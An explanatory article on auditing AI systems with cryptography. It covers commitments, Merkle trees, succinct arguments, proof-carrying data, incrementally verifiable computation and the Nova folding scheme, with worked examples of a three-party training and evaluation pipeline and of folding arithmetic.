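# Proof-carrying data and ledger-based audits of AI systems

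## What it means to verify a computation

Verifiable computation is the field of computer science that studies how one party can check another party's computation with much less work than repeating it. Proof-carrying data, a method from this field, attaches a short cryptographic proof to every message in a computation, so that whoever receives the message can check everything that led up to it. Ledger-based audits instead use an append-only record of what a system did, in which anyone can detect later changes. Researchers now apply both to artificial intelligence, where many developers keep their models private. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that outsiders have to accept published test results without being able to check them.

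Suppose a company announces that its model M, which it trained on dataset D, answered 90% of the questions in test T correctly. An outsider without access to M, D or T wants to check this. The announcement combines claims about what the company ran (a particular training procedure, then a particular scoring script), the inputs (the data in D, the questions in T and the model's starting state) and the results (the finished model and the 90% score). If the outsider reads this in a record a year later, it also matters whether anyone has changed the record since.

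Any of these can fail while the others hold. The company may have made up the number or trained on something other than D. It may have run everything as stated, scored 84%, and then edited the log. Or it may have tested one model and sold another. South and colleagues call this last case a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a vendor tunes a model for safety, reports the safety results, and then serves customers the untuned version because it performs better.

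In general, verifying a computation involves a prover and a verifier. In *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), the verifier specifies a program *f* and an input *x*, and the prover returns an output *y* with evidence that *y* = *f*(*x*). The verifier's check must take far less effort than running *f*. The check does not cover whether *f* was the right program to run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) writes the same condition as Output = Program(Input). This property is called computation integrity.

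### Training and inference as computations

An AI model usually consists of a fixed formula and a long list of numbers, the weights *W*. Inference means evaluating the formula on an input *x* to get an answer: *y* = *f*(*x*, *W*). A language model does this once for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A training step measures the error *L* of the current weights on a batch of examples *B*, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: *W*′ = *W* − η∇*L*(*W*, *B*), where η is the step size. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, *y* = *wx*, with *w* = 2, and the correct answer for *x* = 3 is 9. The model outputs 6. The squared error is 9 and its slope with respect to *w* is −18, so a step of size 0.01 moves *w* to 2.18 and the output to 6.54. Training a large model repeats such steps many thousands of times over billions of weights.

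"M came from D" and "M gave this answer" are both claims of the form Output = Program(Input). The inputs of a training run include the starting weights, the data and the order of the batches. Every random choice made during the run is also an input if the company fixes it in advance and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Allen and colleagues regard the randomness of most training as an obstacle to verifying weights against a training pipeline "even in principle", and they are right about runs whose random choices nobody recorded.

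*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research into verifiable training, verifiable testing and verifiable inference. Verifying the company's announcement requires the first two. A customer who wants to know that M, not a cheaper substitute, wrote an answer also needs verifiable inference.

### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

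The outsider cannot see M, D or T, so the company has to identify them exactly in some other way before any check can begin. The basic tool is a hash function, which maps a string of any length to a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, turns the three letters "abc" into a 256-bit value that begins ba7816bf, and a file of weights hundreds of gigabytes long into a value of the same size. NIST's *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists two properties of an approved function. It is one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input for an output chosen in advance, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Collisions exist because there are more possible files than 256-bit values, but IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* puts the collision resistance of SHA-256 at about 128 bits,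 which means an attacker would need on the order of 2¹²⁸ hash computations to find one.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The company can publish *c* = H(*W*) before the test. If it later has to show the weights, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with *c*, and collision resistance keeps the company from producing a different file with the same hash. A bare hash doesn't hide data that can take only a few values, such as "pass" or "fail", because an outsider can hash each value and look for a match. The usual remedy is to draw a long random string *r* and publish H(*r* ‖ *m*) for the message *m*, where ‖ joins two strings end to end.

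With one hash over the whole of T, the company would have to reveal every question in order to prove anything about one of them. A Merkle tree removes that problem. Take four test records, d₀ to d₃, each holding a question and M's answer. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, hash each record and then hash the hashes in pairs:

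- Leaves: h₀ = H(0 ‖ d₀), h₁ = H(0 ‖ d₁), h₂ = H(0 ‖ d₂), h₃ = H(0 ‖ d₃)
- Pairs: h₀₁ = H(1 ‖ h₀ ‖ h₁), h₂₃ = H(1 ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃)
- Root: H(1 ‖ h₀₁ ‖ h₂₃)

The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The company publishes only the root. To prove that d₂ is in the list, it gives the outsider d₂ and the hashes h₃ and h₀₁. The outsider computes h₂ from d₂, then h₂₃ from h₂ and h₃, then the root from h₀₁ and h₂₃, and compares it with the published root. If anyone had changed a single character of d₂, the two roots would not match. The company must supply one hash for each level of the tree, so a list of a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

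Such a path proves only that d₂ is among the entries this root was computed from. It does not prove that M gave the answer in d₂, or that everybody received the same root. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can present different views to different clients.

A digital signature ties a message to its author. The company holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. It uses the private key to sign, for example, the commitment to M, the root for T and the figure of 90%. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only a holder of the private key can feasibly make one, so the company cannot later deny having made the claim. Signatures add little data. A July 2026 draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, gives sizes as small as 32 bytes for a key and 64 bytes for a signature.

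The word "feasibly" rests on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and recent findings have weakened some of those assumptions. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency had told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several methods, some of them widely used for signing software. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance does not call those methods broken. The two companies say their findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, and NIST (2026), which maintains those standards, remains confident in them after assessing separate results that Anthropic had published. The choice of signature scheme is therefore important for an audit record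 that has to last, because once a scheme is broken, anyone can forge a signature and backdate it.

### Succinct arguments

With the commitments in place, the company can state its test result exactly: "I know weights *W* that hash to the published value, and the scoring script, run with *W* on the questions behind the published root, returns 90%." A succinct argument, usually called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), is a short string π that convinces a verifier of such a statement. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends π once and anyone can check it later. The commitments, the script and the score are public. The prover keeps the weights and the questions private, and together they form the witness.

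A short string can serve as evidence that a long computation was done correctly. Woodcock and colleagues trace this idea to a 1992 theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, which shows that a prover can rewrite any proof so that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen places. The rewriting spreads any error in the computation across the whole text, so a few random checks will almost certainly find it.

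Cryptographers want such a system to have five properties. The first is completeness, which means that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure. The second is soundness, which means that no computationally feasible prover can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. The system is called an "argument" because soundness is limited to feasible provers, and a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat.

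Soundness alone would give the outsider little assurance in this case. A file of weights is far longer than 256 bits, so an astronomical number of possible files share any given hash, and some of them would very probably score 90% on T. The statement that suitable weights *exist* is then true almost regardless of what the company does. The argument must also be a proof of knowledge, which guarantees that the prover has such weights. Cryptology City's *Succinct argument* sets out the formal definition, which requires that for every efficient prover that convinces the verifier, an efficient procedure called an extractor can recover a valid witness from that prover, except with negligible probability. Together with collision resistance, this ties the score to the one file the company committed to.

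Definitions of succinctness differ. Zcash, the cryptocurrency project whose halo2 proof system South and colleagues built on, defines it by the length of the proof, which must grow only polylogarithmically (as a power of the logarithm) with the size of the computation. Cryptology City also requires the checking time to grow slowly, and a verifier who wants to save work needs both. Even if the checking time grows slowly, it can be long for a small computation. South and colleagues proved single inferences of a language model with 250,000 weights, and each proof took 2,781 seconds to make and 2.69 seconds to check. A laptop can do the roughly 51 million arithmetic operations in that inference in a fraction of a second, so a verifier who held the weights could have checked the result faster by running the model. The advantage of the proof was that it could be checked without the weights. *Beyond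 Training* (2026), a review of governance mechanisms for AI in use, found no commercial service offering such proofs for large models at any of the four vendors it covered, and it puts the overhead for frontier models at orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability.

Zero knowledge, the remaining property, means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers define this using a simulator, an algorithm that produces proofs indistinguishable from real ones without knowing the witness. If the simulator can produce such proofs without the model's weights, real proofs cannot leak the weights. Zero knowledge is optional, and Allen and colleagues note that the label "zk" is often applied to systems that lack it. Many blockchain systems with this label use the proofs only because they are short, and the underlying data is already public. The distinction matters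 to a company with secret weights, because a succinct argument without zero knowledge may leak information about them.

### Record, computation and result

Hashes and signatures protect the integrity of the record, which means that nobody has altered an entry since its author made it. Succinct arguments protect the integrity of the computation, which means that the output is what the stated program produces on the stated inputs. The quality of the result is separate from both. It concerns whether the output is good for its purpose, such as whether M is a capable model and whether 90% on T is evidence of that.

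An unaltered record can contain a false claim. Allen and colleagues give the example of a blockchain entry stating that model X received input Y and returned Z. Even if the entry is never changed, it gives no evidence that X produced Z, because anyone with write access to the chain could have added it.

The result can also be misleading even when the record and the computation are both sound. Suppose the company trains M on the questions in T, then commits to the weights, proves every answer and the score, and signs everything. Every check passes and M really did score 90%, but it has memorised the test and does badly on new questions. South and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could game their system this way, and they describe a verified evaluation as "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

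The outsider could ask for another proof, that no question in T occurs in D. This would catch exact copies but miss paraphrases unless someone wrote a program to recognise them, and the check would then be only as reliable as that program. A proof can cover demands about quality only to the extent that someone can express them as a computation. T raises a similar difficulty, because the outsider has never seen it. The root fixes T without showing whether its questions are hard or even sensible, and South and colleagues call results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum". A regulator or another trusted party would have to examine T and vouch for its root.

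There are four ways to check what the company ran. The outsider, or someone the outsider trusts, can repeat the computation and compare the results, which requires access to the model and the data. The company can run the computation on trusted hardware, a processor that isolates the program and signs a statement of which code it ran, but the outsider must then trust the chip's maker. The outsider can demand a proof, which requires no trust in the machine or its owner but takes the prover far more computation than running the program. Finally, the company can keep a tamper-evident record, such as a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so that it cannot later revise its account undetected.

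## Proof-carrying data: a proof attached to every message

A succinct argument covers one computation by one prover, but few results come from a single computation. A model's test score depends on a training run, the training run depends on a dataset, and a different organisation may be responsible for each. Proof-carrying data (PCD) extends succinct arguments to results that depend on several computations, which different provers may carry out. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) introduced PCD with the following example.

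Alice has an input *x* and a function *F*. She runs a long computation to get *y* = *F*(*x*), then puts *y* on her web page with a proof π₁ that *y* = *F*(*x*). Bob later finds the page, chooses a function *G* and computes *z* = *G*(*y*). He wants to convince other people that *z* = *G*(*F*(*x*)).

In PCD, Bob replaces π₁ with a single proof π₂, which attests that he correctly computed *z* = *G*(*y*) for some value *y* and that he holds a valid proof of *y* = *F*(*x*). Bob doesn't run *F* again, and Alice can be offline. The length of π₂ grows only polylogarithmically with Bob's own work and is essentially independent of Alice's. A third person can build on *z* in the same way. If Bob instead published π₁ next to a separate proof that *z* = *G*(*y*), and everyone after him also added a proof, the reader of the thousandth result would have to check a thousand proofs and would need all the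 values in between.

An older technique, secure multiparty computation, also lets parties who distrust each other compute something together correctly. But it requires all of them to exchange messages. Because anyone might pick up *y* from Alice's page, everyone on the internet would have to talk to everyone else, as Chiesa and Tromer note.

### The definition

The version here follows *Recursive Composition and Bootstrapping for SNARKs and Proof-Carrying Data* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2012), which does not require the special hardware that the 2010 definition assumed.

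A distributed computation is a directed graph in which each node is one party's computation at one time and each edge is a message. A party that acts twice appears as two nodes, so the graph has no loops. Nobody has to know the graph in advance. Chiesa (2010) stresses in *Proof-Carrying Data*, a master's thesis on the same construction, that parties can decide as they go what to compute and where to send the result.

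Three things matter at a node: the incoming messages *z*ᵢₙ, an outgoing message *z*ₒᵤₜ, and the local input ℓ, which holds whatever else the party used, such as its program, private data and random choices. The compliance predicate *C* is an efficient program that takes all three and accepts or rejects:

*C*(*z*ₒᵤₜ; ℓ, *z*ᵢₙ) = 1 or 0

The designer of the system chooses *C*. *Proof-carrying data* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2012) gives several examples. *C* can require only that each party ran its program without error. It can also require that the system administrator signed the program, or that an approved compiler produced it.

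A transcript is the whole graph with its messages and local inputs. It is compliant if *C* accepts every outgoing message at every node. A message *z* is compliant if some compliant transcript ends in *z*.

A PCD system for *C* consists of three algorithms:

- Generator: Gen(*k*) takes a security parameter *k* and outputs a reference string σ for making proofs and a verification state τ for checking them.
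- Prover: Prove(σ, *z*ₒᵤₜ, ℓ, *z*ᵢₙ, πᵢₙ) takes a party's data, together with the proofs πᵢₙ that arrived with its incoming messages, and outputs a proof πₒᵤₜ.
- Verifier: Verify(τ, *z*ₒᵤₜ, πₒᵤₜ) accepts or rejects.

If the transcript is compliant and everyone uses Prove, Verify must accept. Making a proof must take time polynomial in the time needed to evaluate *C* at that one node. Checking a proof must take time polynomial in *k*, in the size of *C* and in the length of the message, regardless of how long the message's history is.

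The security requirement is a proof of knowledge, as for a single succinct argument, but the extractor *E* has to recover a whole transcript. Run any efficient prover *P*\* and its extractor on the same σ, and let *P*\* output a message *z* with a proof π while *E* outputs a transcript. The requirement is that

Pr[Verify accepts (*z*, π), but *E*'s transcript is not compliant or does not end in *z*] ≤ negl(*k*)

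where negl(*k*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *k*. In other words, anyone who can produce an accepted proof could also write out a full history of the message, back to the original inputs, in which every step obeys *C*.

The proof guarantees that a message has some compliant history, but there may be many such histories. *Enforcing Language Semantics Using Proof-Carrying Data* (Chong, Tromer and Vaughan, 2014) illustrates this with a game of chess. White sends Black a board and gets back another board, with a proof that legal play can produce it. The proof does not show that the new board follows from the one White sent, so Black may have started from a different game. One remedy is to attach a log of earlier positions, or a hash of that log, to each board and to write the rules so that every move must update it.

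### A three-node pipeline

Suppose a data firm filters a public archive, a lab trains a model on the result, and a testing firm evaluates the model. A customer wants to rely on the final score without trusting any of the three. The archive publishes a file *R* of raw records. A program called Filter deletes every record that contains an email address, which leaves the dataset *D*. A program called Train computes weights *W* from *D* and a seed *q* that sets all the random choices. A program called Score runs *W* on the test questions *T*. The messages contain the hashes *r* = H(*R*), *d* = H(*D*) and *w* = H(*W*), and the parties send the files separately.

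*C* is one program with a case for each kind of message:

- Archive: accept (raw, *r*, *s*) if *s* is the archive's valid signature on *r*.
- Filter: accept (data, *r*, *d*) if the incoming message is (raw, *r*, *s*) and the local input is a file *R* with H(*R*) = *r* and H(Filter(*R*)) = *d*.
- Train: accept (model, *r*, *w*) if the incoming message is (data, *r*, *d*) and the local input is a file *D* and a seed *q* with H(*D*) = *d* and H(Train(*D*, *q*)) = *w*.
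- Evaluate: accept (score, *r*, *w*, *a*) if the incoming message is (model, *r*, *w*) and the local input consists of weights *W* and questions *T* with H(*W*) = *w*, Root(*T*) = *t* and Score(*W*, *T*) = *a*.

The three programs, the archive's public key and the Merkle root *t* of the test are constants inside *C*. The customer receives only (score, *r*, *w*, 90%) and one proof, runs Verify, and compares *r* with the hash on the archive's website. Every message repeats *r* so that the customer can make this comparison. Without it, the customer would face White's problem and learn only that some file with the archive's signature led to the score.

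Suppose the lab restores the deleted records to improve its model. It then trains on a file *D*′ whose hash is not *d*, so the Train case rejects. If the lab claims that *D*′ is the filtered data, the Filter case rejects, because *D*′ is not what Filter produces from *R*. To get an accepted proof, the lab would have to find a hash collision or break the proof system. Colluding with the testing firm would not help, since a proof for the score requires a valid proof for the model. In general, only the last verifier has to be trusted, as Chiesa and Tromer's 2012 overview points out.

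PCD does not stop the lab from reporting different models to different parties. Suppose the lab trains two models on *D* with different seeds. It has the testing firm send the more cautious model's score to a regulator and the more capable model's score to customers, and tells both groups that this is its only model. Each score has a compliant history, so both proofs pass. The lab has broken the rule that everyone must hear about the same model, but *C* can't detect this because it checks one outgoing message at a time. Bitansky and colleagues mention sending the same message to two parties as a property that PCD can't enforce, and say that enforcing it may take additional communication. Here the regulator and the customers would have to compare their values of *w*, for example in a public ledger. The lab could similarly train twenty models and submit only the best, because the other nineteen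 are not part of the history of the message that the customer receives.

The designer could close this gap by writing the seed into *C*, since *r* would then determine *w*. But a real training run involves many other choices, and a predicate that fixed them all would leave the lab nothing to decide.

The predicate can also be wrong. In *SNARKs to the rescue*, Ratliff and Khoury (2020) designed one for COVID-19 contact tracing. In one case, a person who has tested positive proves that they met a second person. The predicate checks a hospital's signature on the test result and requires that the meeting took place at most 14 days before the test. In another case, the second person proves a meeting with a third, without revealing anyone's identity. According to the paper's text, this second meeting should come after a three-day incubation period, because the second person could not have been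 infectious earlier. But the printed predicate requires *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≤ 3 days, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times of the first and second meetings, so it accepts the early meetings and rejects the later ones. A PCD system built on this predicate would enforce the wrong rule even though all its proofs would be valid.

### The hearsay problem

Bob's proof π₂ is about another proof, π₁. His statement is "There are a value *y* and a string π₁ such that *z* = *G*(*y*) and the verifier accepts π₁ for the claim *y* = *F*(*x*)." Soundness means that Bob cannot feasibly prove this statement if it is false, but that alone does not establish that *z* = *G*(*F*(*x*)).

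The statement can be true even when *z* is wrong. Soundness holds only against feasible provers, so it allows acceptable proofs of false claims to exist as long as nobody can find them. For a wrong value *y*′, some string exists that the verifier would accept as a proof of *y*′ = *F*(*x*). Bob's statement is therefore true for *z* = *G*(*y*′), even though nobody knows the string. Soundness rules out only proofs of false statements, so it does not rule out a proof of this one. Chiesa and Tromer call evidence that rests on earlier proofs in this way "hearsay".

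Two years earlier, Valiant's *Incrementally Verifiable Computation* had explained the difference using two reasonable people, A and B. If A is convinced that B is convinced of a claim, A has some evidence for it. Being convinced only that B *could be* convinced gives A no evidence, because even a reasonable person can be misled.

The argument works if π₂ is a proof of knowledge, because an extractor can then recover an actual *y* and π₁ from Bob. Bob and the extractor are both efficient, so together they form an efficient algorithm that outputs π₁. Soundness therefore applies to π₁, and *y* = *F*(*x*) except with negligible probability. If Alice had built on somebody else's work, the same reasoning would apply again, with Bob and his extractor acting as the prover of π₁, and so on back to the first input.

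Repeated extraction can take too much computation. If each extraction runs the prover twice, extracting a history of 50 steps takes 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁵. The number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so the extractor no longer counts as efficient. Soundness then no longer applies, and the security proof fails. For the proof to work on long chains, the extractor can do little more than run the prover once.

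### Signature cards

The only known way to extract the secret efficiently was to make the prover query an oracle, an outside source of answers, and to read the secret from those queries. This is usually a random oracle, an idealised public function with random outputs that both prover and verifier can query. The method fails in a chain of proofs because Bob has to prove that the verifier accepted π₁. If the verifier queries an oracle, Bob's statement is about a computation with oracle queries, which the known succinct arguments, based on probabilistically checkable proofs, cannot handle.

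Chiesa and Tromer solved this with an oracle that only the prover uses. Each party holds a signature card, a tamper-proof token containing a secret signing key. Given an input *x* and a number *n*, the card draws *n* random bits and returns them with a signature on *x* and the bits together. The verifier only checks signatures, which is an ordinary computation that the next proof can cover.

The starting point is an interactive protocol in which the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them. The prover obtains its challenges from the card instead, and makes four calls for each proof:

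1. It submits the statement and the witness (the local input, the incoming messages and their proofs) and gets a signature on them. From here on, it has to prove an enlarged statement, that it knows a valid witness *and* that this signature on the witness is genuine.
2. It submits the enlarged statement and gets the first random challenge.
3. It submits its answer to the first challenge and gets the second one.
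4. It submits the finished proof and gets a final signature.

The signatures on the challenges show that the card drew each one after the prover had written down its previous answer, so the prover could not fit its answers to challenges it already knew. The first call makes extraction easy because a prover that never showed its witness to a card would have to forge a signature. The extractor can therefore run the prover once, record its calls and find the witness among them. That witness contains the proofs of the incoming messages, so the extractor looks up the witnesses for those proofs in the same record and rebuilds the graph backwards from the final message.

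Apart from the cards, the construction needs only collision-resistant hashing and signatures, which are among the mildest assumptions in cryptography. But everyone has to trust the maker of the cards. Anyone who obtained the signing key could sign challenges they chose themselves, and the soundness argument would fail. The card is also a bottleneck, because the whole witness has to pass through it. In the pipeline above, the lab would have to feed its entire training set into a smartcard. Chiesa and Tromer suggest that security chips already present in computers or a trusted internet service could replace the card.

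The 2010 construction was not zero-knowledge, so a lab could not rely on it to keep its weights secret. Chiesa and Tromer saw no fundamental barrier to a zero-knowledge version, and Bitansky and colleagues found that chaining zero-knowledge succinct arguments produces one. They also removed the need for the card for a large class of computations, but this required stronger assumptions about extraction.

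### A single chain: incrementally verifiable computation

PCD generalizes incrementally verifiable computation (IVC), an idea Valiant published in 2008. He imagined a computation that takes humanity many generations. Each generation passes on the machine's current state and a proof that this state is correct, because its successors might otherwise abandon the project. IVC turns any program into one that outputs such a pair (*c*ᵢ, πᵢ) at regular intervals, where *c*ᵢ is the content of the memory after *i* steps and πᵢ is a short proof that *c*ᵢ is correct.

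The simplest method is to keep every past state as evidence. For a program that takes *t* steps and uses memory of size *k*, the record has size *tk*, and each verifier must read all of it. With a trillion steps and a megabyte of memory, the record is an exabyte. An ordinary succinct argument shortens the proof, but the prover still needs storage on the order of *t* to make it.

Valiant's method merges proofs as the computation proceeds. Given one proof that the machine gets from *c*₀ to *c*₁ and another that it gets from *c*₁ to *c*₂, the prover makes a new proof, of the same length, that it has seen both. The new proof then serves as the proof that the machine gets from *c*₀ to *c*₂. Merging in pairs gives a tree with only about 40 levels for a trillion steps, so extraction remains feasible even if the extractor's running time grows several-fold at each level. PCD cannot always use such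 a tree, because the parties may not know what comes next, and its chains can be as long as the computation.

Valiant could prove his scheme secure only under what he called an "unusual and very strong assumption" about extraction. Chiesa and Tromer consider this assumption implausible because the extractor would have to recover a witness of length 3*n* from a proof of length *n* without seeing any oracle calls. That would mean witnesses for a huge class of problems can be compressed to a third of their size.

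IVC is the case of PCD in which the graph is a single path and *C* checks that each state follows from the previous one by one step of a fixed machine. A training run has this form if the state is the current weights and each step is one update, which is why later work on proofs of training builds on IVC. PCD also allows many parties, arbitrary graphs, inputs that arrive during the computation, and predicates other than correct execution. More recently, Afshar and Goyal's *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge* extended IVC to streamed data, with zero knowledge and under standard assumptions.

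### The difference from proof-carrying code

The name "proof-carrying data" alludes to proof-carrying code, a method from 1996 for running programs from untrusted sources. As Necula describes it, the host first defines a safety policy. The programmer supplies a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof before running the code. The check uses no cryptography, and its result is certain.

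Such a proof covers everything the program could do on any input, and the host then runs the program. In PCD, the sender has already run the program, and the proof covers that one run. If the archive's Filter program came with proof-carrying code, the data firm could be sure that Filter would never write outside its own memory. The customer would need PCD to be sure that the data firm had actually applied Filter to *R*. PCD proofs can also build on each other, which proofs in proof-carrying code do not.

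Chiesa and Tromer suggest combining the two methods in a predicate that first checks a program's safety proof and then checks that the outgoing message is the program's output. An accepted message then comes from a correct run of a program with the required property, even if the receiver never sees the program.

### The first proposed uses

Chiesa and Tromer proposed PCD as a general approach to computer security, and AI was not among their examples. They started with integrity, meaning evidence that every party followed the rules. In their online game example, the rules are the virtual world's laws of physics, and each player's choices are local inputs that the predicate does not fix. Game companies usually prevent cheating with a central server, which limits how many people can play. With PCD, the players' computers could exchange messages directly, attaching to each message a proof that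 it obeys those laws.

Their example of information flow control is a room of machines that process both secret and non-secret data. Only non-secret results may leave the room. A classifier signs every non-secret input. The predicate accepts a message if it carries such a signature, or if it is the correct output of the scheduled program on compliant inputs. A censor at the exit checks the proof on each outgoing message. Only the censor has to work properly, because a result that secret data has altered, through a bug or a deliberate leak, will not have a valid proof. The example assumes that somebody has fixed in advance which program runs on which data, because otherwise the choice of program could depend on a secret.

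Proof-carrying data can isolate faults in systems assembled from parts of uncertain origin, such as chips from many suppliers. Each component checks the proofs on its inputs and attaches proofs to its outputs. The first sound component after a faulty one detects the fault and stops, so the damage does not spread. Identifying the supplier at fault would also require components to sign their messages, since a receiver could otherwise attach a bad proof to a good message and blame the sender.

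None of these systems existed when Chiesa and Tromer described them. In 2012 they still wrote that the probabilistically checkable proofs the systems would rely on were "not yet of practical relevance". Two years later, Chong and colleagues estimated that producing the proofs would increase the computation required by several orders of magnitude, although checking one already took only milliseconds. They expected the proofs to be practical mainly for security-critical systems, or for a small trusted core within a larger system.

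## How proofs are chained, and what their security rests on

In proof-carrying data, each party has to prove that it obeyed the compliance predicate and that its inputs arrived with valid proofs. Checking those earlier proofs is itself a computation that must be proved, which adds work at every step. Cryptographers have found three ways to limit this work: full recursion, accumulation and folding. They differ in how much checking each party does at its own step and how much it leaves to the last verifier.

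### Full recursion

Bitansky and colleagues used the most direct method. Each party makes one succinct argument about a program *R*. *On the Simulation-Extractability of Proof-Carrying Data* (Abdolmaleki, Campanelli and colleagues, 2025) calls *R* the recursion circuit. The public input of *R* is the outgoing message, and its witness contains the party's local data and the incoming messages with their proofs. *R* accepts if the compliance predicate accepts and the argument's verifier accepts every incoming proof. The argument about *R* is the new PCD proof, and the last verifier checks only that argument.

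*R* therefore contains a verifier for statements about *R*. This is possible only because the verifier of a succinct argument is much smaller than the program it checks. If checking a proof took as many operations as running *R*, *R* would have to be larger than itself.

A prover first rewrites the program as a list of constraints, which are equations that each contain one multiplication. The recursion overhead is the number of extra constraints a step needs to check earlier proofs. *Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, compares the overhead of several methods with that of its own, which is about 10,000 constraints. Full recursion with the most compact arguments needs more than ten times as many. Those arguments also require a trusted setup for each program, a procedure that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps the numbers can forge proofs. Full recursion without a trusted setup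 needs over a hundred times Nova's overhead, or more than a million constraints per step.

The most compact arguments consist of points on an elliptic curve, and the coordinates of these points are numbers modulo a prime *q*. The curve has *r* points, where *r* is another prime, and the constraints that the argument can prove are equations modulo *r*. A circuit that checks the argument therefore has to imitate arithmetic modulo *q* using arithmetic modulo *r*, which is slow. A curve with *q* = *r* would avoid this problem, but discrete logarithms on it are easy to compute, so it would be insecure.

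In 2014 Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza solved this with a cycle of two curves, in which the *q* of each curve is the *r* of the other. A circuit for one curve checks arguments made on the other, and the prover alternates between them. zkSecurity's *The zero-knowledge attack of the year might just have happened* (2023) notes that most recursive systems now use the Pallas and Vesta curves, which Zcash specified.

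### Accumulation

In arguments without a trusted setup, verification is often quick except for one slow step, which takes longer for larger programs. Halo, which Bowe, Grigg and Hopwood published in 2019, postpones that step.

To see why postponing is safe, suppose that two proofs each leave a long sum to check, with the claims *S*₁ = *a*₁ and *S*₂ = *a*₂. Instead of computing either sum, a party takes a random number *r* and passes on the single claim

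*S*₁ + *rS*₂ = *a*₁ + *ra*₂

If either original claim was false, at most one value of *r* makes the combined claim true. The party can merge the next claim into this one in the same way, so at most one claim, called the accumulator, is ever pending. Each step's circuit does the quick part of the check and confirms that the party merged the claims correctly. The last verifier checks the final proof and then does the slow part once, for the accumulator. This slow part takes time proportional to the size of one step, regardless of the number of steps.

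Halo's prover still has to produce a succinct argument at every step, and Kothapalli and colleagues put its overhead at more than 13 times Nova's. Benedikt Bünz and co-authors turned Halo's idea into a general theory in 2020, and in 2021 they showed that the argument at each step does not have to be succinct. They split the accumulator into a short part, which the circuit handles, and a long part, which the provers pass along outside it. This cut the overhead to a little over four times Nova's, and a later update roughly halved that.

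### Folding

In Nova, which appeared in 2021, the prover merges the unproved statements along the chain instead of producing an argument at each step. Only the merged statement needs checking at the end.

Nova writes each step in a form called R1CS. Three fixed matrices *A*, *B* and *C* describe the program, and a vector *Z* lists every value in the computation together with the constant 1. The step is correct if

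(*AZ*) ∘ (*BZ*) = *CZ*

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because of this multiplication, adding two correct solutions does not give a correct solution. Nova therefore relaxes the equation by adding a number *u* and an error vector *E*:

(*AZ*) ∘ (*BZ*) = *u*·(*CZ*) + *E*

The constant in *Z* also becomes *u*. An ordinary solution has *u* = 1 and *E* = 0. To fold two solutions, the prover first computes the cross term

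*T* = *AZ*₁ ∘ *BZ*₂ + *AZ*₂ ∘ *BZ*₁ − *u*₁·*CZ*₂ − *u*₂·*CZ*₁

and commits to it. The verifier then picks a random challenge *r*, and the folded solution is

- *Z* = *Z*₁ + *rZ*₂
- *u* = *u*₁ + *ru*₂
- *E* = *E*₁ + *rT* + *r*²*E*₂

Suppose a program has the single rule *x*·*x* = *y*, whose relaxed form is *x*·*x* = *u*·*y* + *E*. The (*x*, *y*) pairs (3, 9) and (4, 16) both satisfy the original rule. Their cross term is 3·4 + 4·3 − 16 − 9 = −1. With *r* = 2, folding gives *x* = 3 + 2·4 = 11, *y* = 9 + 2·16 = 41, *u* = 1 + 2 = 3 and *E* = 2·(−1) = −2. These values satisfy the relaxed rule, since 11² = 121 and 3·41 − 2 = 121.

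Now suppose the prover cheats and replaces 16 by 15. The folded values for *r* = 2 are *x* = 11, *y* = 39 and *u* = 3, and since 121 − 3·39 = 4, the prover needs *E* = 4. *E* is *r* times the cross term, so a prover who knew in advance that *r* would be 2 could claim a cross term of 2 and pass. If the prover has to commit first, the same claim almost always fails. For a general *r*, the required error is

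(3 + 4*r*)² − (1 + *r*)(9 + 15*r*) = *r*²

while a claimed cross term *t* supplies only *rt*. The two are equal only if *r* = *t* or *r* = 0. A prover who has committed to *t* = 2 and then receives *r* = 5 needs an error of 25 and has 10. The Nova software uses challenges of 128 bits, so *r* has about 2¹²⁸ possible values, and at most two of them would let this cheat succeed.

In a real program these vectors can have millions of entries, and the verifier handles only commitments to them. Nova uses Pedersen commitments, which are points on an elliptic curve. The commitment to *v*₁ + *rv*₂ equals the commitment to *v*₁ plus *r* times the commitment to *v*₂, so the verifier can fold the commitments without seeing the vectors. A fresh step has no error term, so the verifier multiplies only two curve points by *r*, one for the cross term and one for the step's private values. This is why Nova's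 overhead stays near 10,000 constraints whatever the size of the step.

To build a chain, the prover runs an enlarged program at each step that performs one step of the original computation, folds the previous step into a running statement, and outputs a hash of the step number, the first state, the new state and the running statement. The next step takes these values as input and checks them against the hash. The last verifier needs a solution to the running statement and a solution to the final step.

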